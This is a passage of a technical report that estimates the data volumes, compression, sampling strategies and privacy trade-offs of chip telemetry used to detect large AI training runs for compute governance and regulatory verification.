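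Rahman and Tajdari record nine signals once a second. If each value takes four bytes, a chip produces 36 bytes per second. A facility with 100,000 chips then produces 3.6 megabytes (MB) per second, or about 114 terabytes (TB) a year. The table applies the same calculation to other sampling rates, with 1 petabyte (PB) equal to 1,000 TB. Its figures are calculated, not measured, and leave out timestamps and compression.

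| Readings from each chip | Per chip, per second | 100,000 chips, per second | 100,000 chips, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 signals, once a minute | 0.6 bytes | 60 kB | 1.9 TB |
| 9 signals, every 10 s | 3.6 bytes | 360 kB | 11 TB |
| 9 signals, 1 Hz | 36 bytes | 3.6 MB | 114 TB |
| 9 signals, 10 Hz | 360 bytes | 36 MB | 1.1 PB |
| 1 current channel, 400 Hz | 800 bytes | 80 MB | 2.5 PB |
| 1 current channel, 39,000 Hz | 78 kB | 7.8 GB | 246 PB |
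| 1 current channel, 200,000 Hz | 400 kB | 40 GB | 1,260 PB |
| 1 current channel, 10 MHz | 20 MB | 2 TB | 63,000 PB |

The current channels use two bytes per value. A channel sampled at 400 Hz can represent frequencies up to 200 Hz, the range in which the phases of training differ most. The rate in the 39,000 Hz row is 1/256 of Gargiulo and Kulp's nominal 10 MHz recording rate. Their equipment ran slightly slower, so the earlier table gives their lowest rate as 38,000 Hz. Kimpson's monitor for a single GPU took about 200,000 samples per second.

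Nine signals at 1 Hz would use little of a datacentre's network capacity. They total 3.6 MB per second, or about 29 megabits per second, which is less than many home internet connections can carry. A current channel at 39,000 Hz needs 62 gigabits per second for the whole facility. A datacentre network could also handle that, but a year of recordings would take up 246 PB, enough to fill more than 12,000 disks of 20 TB each. No study appears to have compared how accurately the same jobs can be classified from these two kinds of data, so it is unclear what an operator would gain from the extra storage.

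The signals don't all need the same sampling rate. An operator could read power ten times a second and the other eight signals once a minute. Each chip would then produce 40.5 bytes per second, only 13% more than with all nine signals at 1 Hz. On chips that refresh their power reading every 100 milliseconds, sampling power at 10 Hz would capture oscillations up to 5 Hz, which includes the iteration frequency of most large training runs.

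### Timestamps, signatures and compression

The archive also has to record when and where each reading was taken. Adding an eight-byte timestamp to each row of nine values raises the rate from 36 to 44 bytes per second. A database that stores a separate timestamp with every value needs 108 bytes per second. Real polling is irregular, so the log has to include the actual times. If the sampling interval were perfectly regular, one start time per minute would be enough.

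A digital signature lets the recipient check that nobody has changed the readings since the chip signed them. Common signatures are 64 bytes long, so signing each row would more than double its size. Signing a minute of readings together adds about one byte per second, but the recipient can't check any of them until the minute is over. Sending readings in batches also saves bandwidth, because a four-byte value sent on its own typically needs at least 40 bytes of network headers. All the figures here assume that the readings are authentic.

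Compression reduces the amount of data. Memory use and temperature change slowly, so software can store the differences between successive values in far fewer bits than the values themselves. This method also works well for regularly spaced timestamps.

*Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) covers 28 days of data from about 70 nodes of a research datacentre in Trieste, recorded mostly at 1 Hz. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of 1 Hz readings from Summit. *M100 ExaData* (Borghesi, Di Santi and colleagues, 2023) publishes two and a half years of data from Marconi100, a supercomputer in Bologna.

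| System | Nodes | Readings per second | Period | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trieste | about 70 | 310,000 | 28 days | 2.3 TB | 366 GB |
| Summit | 4,626 | 460,000 | 1 year | not stated | 8.5 TB |
| Marconi100 | over 980 | not stated | 934 days | 49.9 TB | about 430 GB |

The Trieste archive uses about 0.5 bytes per value and the Summit archive about 0.6. At four bytes per value, the formula gives 58 TB a year for Summit, nearly seven times the actual size. If the nine GPU signals compressed equally well, a year of 1 Hz readings from 100,000 chips would take 14 to 17 TB instead of 114 TB.

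The published figures for Summit are slightly inconsistent. Shin and colleagues describe the compressed stream as 1 MB per second, which would total about 32 TB a year. The archive may be smaller than that because its file format compressed the data further. Even 32 TB a year would be less than the formula predicts.

Marconi100's data shrank by a factor of about 116, compared with 6.3 in Trieste. The difference probably comes more from the uncompressed format than from the readings. Borghesi and colleagues first exported the data as text files, which are bulky, and then converted them to Parquet, a format that stores all the values of a column together. They also removed redundant measurements and cut every timestamp to the whole second. They considered the milliseconds meaningless because these mainly reflected collection delays, and the more regular timestamps compressed better. With readings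 taken ten times a second, the same step would erase the timing within each second.

GPU readings may compress less well than these archives do. In Trieste, they account for only 0.2% of the rows, while readings from individual processor cores account for about 70%. Many of those cores may have been idle, and an idle core produces nearly constant values, which compress well. A busy GPU's power fluctuates from one reading to the next. A current channel at 39,000 Hz would be even harder to compress, because the last few bits of each sample are mostly noise, and no lossless method can shrink random noise.

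GPU rows make up a small share of these archives, so an operator who only wants to classify GPU jobs needs much less data than the archives hold. Cankur and colleagues report that Perlmutter collects 14 counters from each of its 7,168 GPUs every ten seconds. With four-byte values, the formula gives 40 kB per second, or 1.3 TB a year before compression.

Ordinary hardware can receive readings at these rates. Pasianotto and colleagues tested three open-source databases and found that the fastest could take in 2.66 million values per second on a machine with 18 processor cores. Nine signals at 1 Hz from 100,000 chips produce 900,000 values per second, about a third of that rate. Their database stores incoming data uncompressed for speed, and a separate process regularly exports it to compressed files. If the database is unreachable, each node keeps its readings until it can send them, so a network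 fault doesn't have to leave a gap in the data.

Summit divides the collection work among 16 service nodes, each collecting readings from 288 compute nodes. The readings come from a small controller on each compute node's circuit board and travel over a separate management network, so collecting them does not slow the jobs. The service nodes add the timestamps, on average 2.5 seconds after the measurement and at most 5 seconds after. This reduces the controllers' work slightly but makes it hard to line up rapid changes on different nodes.

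### When local summaries save data

Instead of sending every reading, a node could calculate the classifier's features itself and send only those. Whether this saves data depends on the number of features and how often a new window starts. If a window yields F features and a new one starts every s seconds, and all the numbers are the same size, the summary is smaller than the readings only if

F < S × f<sub>s</sub> × s.

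Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 features per window and start a new window every 15 seconds. The nine signals produce only 135 readings in that time, so the features are larger than the raw readings, at about 44 bytes per second compared with 36. They would be smaller only if windows started more than 18.4 seconds apart. With non-overlapping 60-second windows, they would take 11 bytes per second.

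The result is very different for a fast sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp use 30 features for each five-second recording, which take 24 bytes per second if each feature takes four bytes. The current samples take 78,000 bytes per second at 39,000 Hz and 20 million at 10 MHz. For 100,000 chips, the features add up to 2.4 MB per second, or 76 TB a year, which is less than the raw 1 Hz telemetry. A current probe on every chip would therefore be a problem for whoever has to buy, install and maintain the probes, but not necessarily for the network. (At 39,000 Hz, only 24 of the features remain, so the rate would be slightly lower.)

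This requires processing the data close to the sensor. Each node needs hardware that can calculate spectra continuously, and the operator has to keep the software on every node up to date. If half the nodes run an older version that calculates a feature differently, the classifier receives two kinds of input under the same name.

Sending only the classifier's result would save even more. One four-byte probability every 15 seconds from each of 100,000 chips adds up to 0.84 TB a year. But if a better classifier appears, the operator can't apply it to old jobs using only the stored probabilities. Storing features allows some retraining, but the operator can't calculate new features from them. A later version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for example, added measures of how quickly memory use levels off. They could calculate these for earlier runs because they had kept the readings.

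In their analysis of Summit, Shin and colleagues reduced each ten-second block to its minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, replacing ten readings with four numbers. This preserves the size of short peaks but loses the order of the readings within each block, although they describe it as a way to avoid losing information. The public dataset, *Long Term Per-Component Power and Thermal Measurements of the OLCF Summit System*, consists mainly of ten-second and one-minute means. Oak Ridge kept the original 1 Hz archive, which would show some of the faster swings that these means hide.

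### Short bursts and triggered recording

An operator could also record at a high rate for only a few seconds at a time. A five-second burst at 39,000 Hz takes 390 kB. One burst per chip per hour averages 108 bytes per second, so 100,000 chips would produce about 340 TB a year, compared with 246 PB if they recorded continuously at that rate.

Bursts reduce the amount of data by skipping 99.9% of the run time, so a burst can easily miss the most useful events. With one optimiser update every 20 seconds, as in the earlier example, a burst contains a complete update at most a quarter of the time. Over a day of hourly bursts at random moments, however, the chance that no burst contains a complete update is only about 0.1% (0.75<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.001). Bursts therefore suit jobs that last for days much better than jobs that last for minutes. Random timing also keeps the bursts from repeatedly landing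 at the same point in the job's update cycle.

The chips in a large job can record at different times. If 1,000 chips each record one five-second burst per hour and the start times are evenly spread, a new burst begins every 3.6 seconds, so at least one chip is always recording. Because the chips do nearly the same work, their combined bursts give an almost continuous record of the job. Combining them requires knowing which chips belong to the job, and the scheduler can provide that information.

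Slow telemetry could also trigger fast recording. A chip might send one reading per second and switch on the fast channel only when the classifier's confidence is low or the power pattern changes. How much data this saves depends on how often the fast channel switches on. A rule that records whenever the classifier detects likely training would run almost constantly at a facility that mostly trains models. It would be easier to plan for one burst near the start of each job, once the chips are busy. The Perlmutter study covers 75,703 jobs in one month, each on at least four GPUs, so one burst per GPU for each job would have taken at least 118 GB.

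To capture what happened just before the trigger, each chip needs a buffer that continually overwrites its oldest samples. One minute of samples at 39,000 Hz takes 4.7 MB per chip, which is trivial for a modern node. At 10 MHz, it takes 1.2 GB.

Triggered recording misses anything that doesn't show up in the slow readings. It also produces a biased archive. If the system keeps fast data only from suspicious moments, researchers can't use the archive to estimate how often the trigger misses something, and a classifier trained on it would have few examples of ordinary work. Recording some bursts at random times as well would help with both problems.

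Summit's sensors use a much simpler trigger, sending a value only when it changes. This eliminates nearly all the data from a steady signal without losing any information. But when no value arrives, either the value hasn't changed or the reading got lost, so the system needs an occasional message to confirm that the sensor still works.

### Keeping raw data for a limited time

If the operator deletes raw data after a fixed period, the archive's maximum size is the data rate multiplied by that period. Thirty days of the nine signals at 1 Hz would take 9.3 TB for 100,000 chips. One week at 39,000 Hz would take 4.7 PB in a central archive, but the nodes could instead store the data on their own disks. A node with eight chips would need about 377 GB for the week, which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive. The network would then carry only the requested recordings.

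How long the nodes should keep data depends on how long it takes someone to notice that the data matter. A day may be enough to check a false alarm, but large training runs last for weeks or months, and an auditor may ask about a run only after it has ended. If the nodes delete data after a week, the auditor finds only the final week of a run that has just finished, and nothing from one that finished ten days ago.

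Operators often keep coarse data for much longer than fine data. For example, the Blue Waters dataset, which Samsi and colleagues list alongside their own, covers 80 months with processor and GPU readings every 60 seconds. Pasianotto and colleagues object to reducing the resolution of older data, because analysts then can't match power readings to short events in a program. They keep everything at full resolution, which is practical with 70 nodes and 366 GB a month. Keeping compressed GPU telemetry at 1 Hz would probably be practical for 100,000 chips too, but keeping everything at 39,000 Hz is much less realistic.

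### Monitoring a sample of chips

A large training run uses many chips, so a monitor doesn't have to observe all of them to find it. If the run uses a fraction q of the chips and the operator monitors n chips chosen at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one chip from the run is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

If a run uses 1% of a facility's chips, monitoring 300 chips chosen at random gives a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, of including at least one of the run's chips. At a facility with 100,000 chips, 300 is 0.3% of the total. The required number hardly depends on the facility's size, but it depends strongly on the run's share of the chips. The same probability requires only 29 monitored chips for a run on 10% of the chips, and about 3,000 for a run on 0.1%.

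Monitoring 300 chips at 39,000 Hz would produce 23 MB per second, or about 740 TB a year. This is feasible, though it is still more data than 1 Hz telemetry from every chip would produce. It would also need far fewer probes than monitoring every chip at 39,000 Hz, which may matter more than the reduction in data.

The classifier can miss a chip from the run even when that chip is in the sample. If it flags a training chip with a probability of 90%, the chance of at least one correct alarm falls to about 93%. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a 1% false-alarm rate per chip, a sample of 300 produces about three false alarms on average, which is also the average number of sampled chips that belong to the run. A single alarm should therefore only lead to a closer look at the other chips in the same job. A random sample is also a poor guide to a run's size, because three flagged chips could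 belong to one large job or to three small ones.

If the operator samples ten new chips each day, the chance of detecting a 30-day run on 1% of the chips is 95%, the same as when sampling 300 chips on one day. The sample would include chips from a one-day run only about 10% of the time.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applies similar reasoning to rules on AI training, although the chips in this proposal record something other than telemetry. At random times, the chip's built-in software would copy the part of the neural network in its memory to the owner's storage. It would also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the copy changes, and keep it for an inspector. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to explain how each recorded network came about. The number of chips to inspect in each period of T<sub>m</sub> days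 is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q(1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup>))] × T<sub>m</sub>/T,

where p is the desired probability of detection, f is the average number of copies per chip per day and T is the length of the run in days. Shavit writes the share q as H/(aTC), where H is the total number of calculations in the run, a is the number that one chip can do in a day and C is the number of chips the owner has. The term in parentheses after q is the probability that a chip made at least one copy during the period.

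With one copy every ten days and a 30-day period, that probability is 95%. If a 30-day run used 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to check 314 chips for a 95% chance of detecting it, compared with 299 if every chip in the run held evidence. Recording a tenth as often would raise the number to about 1,150, because most chips in the run would have recorded nothing.

Shavit also estimates how many inspections it would take to detect training runs of different sizes with 90% probability. For an owner with 100,000 chips, it would take about 24,300 inspections a year to detect runs as large as the one that trained the 2020 language model GPT-3, and 771 a year to detect runs about 30 times as large.

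In Shavit's design, every chip keeps a record, and inspectors choose later which records to examine. An operator who installs fast sensors on only 300 chips has to choose those chips in advance and can't examine fast readings from the others later. Telemetry could follow Shavit's design if every node kept its raw readings for a month and inspectors retrieved only a sample.

Choosing chips by job may also be better than choosing them at random. Perlmutter allocates all four GPUs of a node to a job even when the user asks for fewer, so recording one GPU per job would cut the data by at least three quarters. However, the recorded GPU might be idle, since Cankur and colleagues think this policy leaves some GPUs in small jobs unused. A monitor could first check which GPUs are active by reading their utilisation, which adds very little overhead.

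Omnistat monitors every chip but divides the signals among them. AMD's GPUs can count at most eight kinds of event at a time, but the tool needs 16 counters to cover the main types of calculation. Polo and colleagues describe a setting in which the even-numbered GPUs in a node count some types and the odd-numbered GPUs count the rest. The combined counts describe the node's work if its GPUs are all doing roughly the same thing. AI developers have used Omnistat on up to 68,000 GPUs of the supercomputer Frontier.

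### What governance proposals require

Proposals for regulating AI often rely on information about chips, but they usually describe what to measure without specifying how often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms from such proposals. Four of the monitoring mechanisms involve measuring computing activity.

| Mechanism | Information | Ansari's assessment |
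|---|---|---|
| Provider records | chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw | deployable now |
| Workload classification | power, network traffic, chip and memory activity | deployable now with cooperative users |
| Facility power monitoring | energy use | deployable now for coarse detection |
| On-chip metering | number of calculations | requires research and development |

The legal thresholds in force or recently proposed are based on the total computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ansari points out that these rules rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

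Checking such a total doesn't require quick decisions. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, Shavit's figure for an NVIDIA H100, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 116,000 chip-days. Even 10,000 chips at full speed would need almost 12 days. One estimate per chip per day would therefore be enough for a reporting rule and would take only 0.4 MB a day for 100,000 chips. A rule meant to stop a forbidden run soon after it starts would need faster decisions.

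The estimate must account for whether the chip was training a model and how many calculations it did. Activity counters like Perlmutter's could provide an approximate count, by the method Cankur and colleagues use to estimate calculation rates. Averages over ten seconds or a minute are enough, because the count depends only on total activity.

Separating training from inference is a stricter requirement. Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs but allow inference. Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not whether the chips were used for training or inference. Shavit's proposal has a similar gap. Chips also run climate models and other programs that the rules don't cover, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to recognise these programs. A telemetry classifier could help by indicating which chips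 should record copies of a network.

Ansari supports the assessment of workload classification by citing a reported 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, from classifiers trained on datasets such as the MIT recordings. If that figure comes from the labelled MIT jobs, which are all training jobs, it doesn't measure what a regulator needs. Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% is more relevant, although it comes from short runs on at most eight GPUs.

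### Secrecy

Companies are unlikely to accept monitoring that reveals how they build their models. Shavit requires that the system not expose a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data or the settings of the run. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine signals privacy-preserving because reading them requires no access to any of these. The software collects none of this information directly, but other people may still be able to infer a good deal from the readings.

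The classifiers in the MIT experiments could usually tell which network a job was training, which is a leak for a company that wants to keep its choice of network secret. The fingerprint dictionary of Jakobsche and colleagues shows that even one-minute averages can reveal the program and the size of its input. Both methods need earlier recordings of the same network or program, so they pose less of a threat to a completely new design.

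Finer readings add details that don't depend on earlier examples. Readings taken a few times a second can show how long each training iteration takes. The iteration time, number of chips and approximate chip speed can be used to estimate the amount of computation per iteration, which depends on the size of the model and the amount of data in each batch. Pauses show how often the job saves its state or fails. A competitor could use this information to judge a project's progress.

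Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions, and others who reconstructed users' text from information about which parts of a model processed each word. These results suggest that an archive of raw current samples from every chip would be a valuable target for theft, which is a separate problem from its size. They don't establish a sampling rate above which monitoring becomes unsafe, because the sensors and conditions varied.

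Removing names from the data gives only partial protection. Borghesi and colleagues replaced the identifiers of jobs, users and nodes in the Marconi100 data with random numbers, and dropped most of the administrators' alert data because it was nearly impossible to anonymise. The readings still show how each job behaved, so someone who knows a program's usual pattern might recognise the program.

Local summaries reveal less, and a single label such as "training" reveals almost nothing about the model. Features reveal more than a label. For example, one of Gargiulo and Kulp's 30 features is the frequency at which the current's pattern repeats, which in a training job can be the iteration rate. Anyone designing a system for secrecy would have to check what each feature gives away as well as how much it helps the classifier.

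The less data the system keeps, the harder it is to resolve a dispute. If a classifier labels a chemistry simulation as a forbidden training run and the system has kept only the label, neither the company nor the regulator can show whether the label was right, and nobody can run an improved classifier on the job.

Shavit's use of hashes suggests a way to preserve the raw data without giving it to the regulator. The company could store the readings and send the regulator only a hash of each hour's data from each chip. With 32-byte hashes, 100,000 chips would send the regulator 28 GB a year. If a dispute arose, the company would produce the readings for the relevant hours, and the regulator would recalculate the hashes to check that nobody had changed them. The two sides could also agree to run a new classifier on the company's computers and release only the result.

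The company would have to pay to store 202 GB per chip for 30 days of samples at 39,000 Hz, or about 20 PB for the whole facility. The nine signals at 1 Hz would take less than 0.1 GB per chip over the same period.
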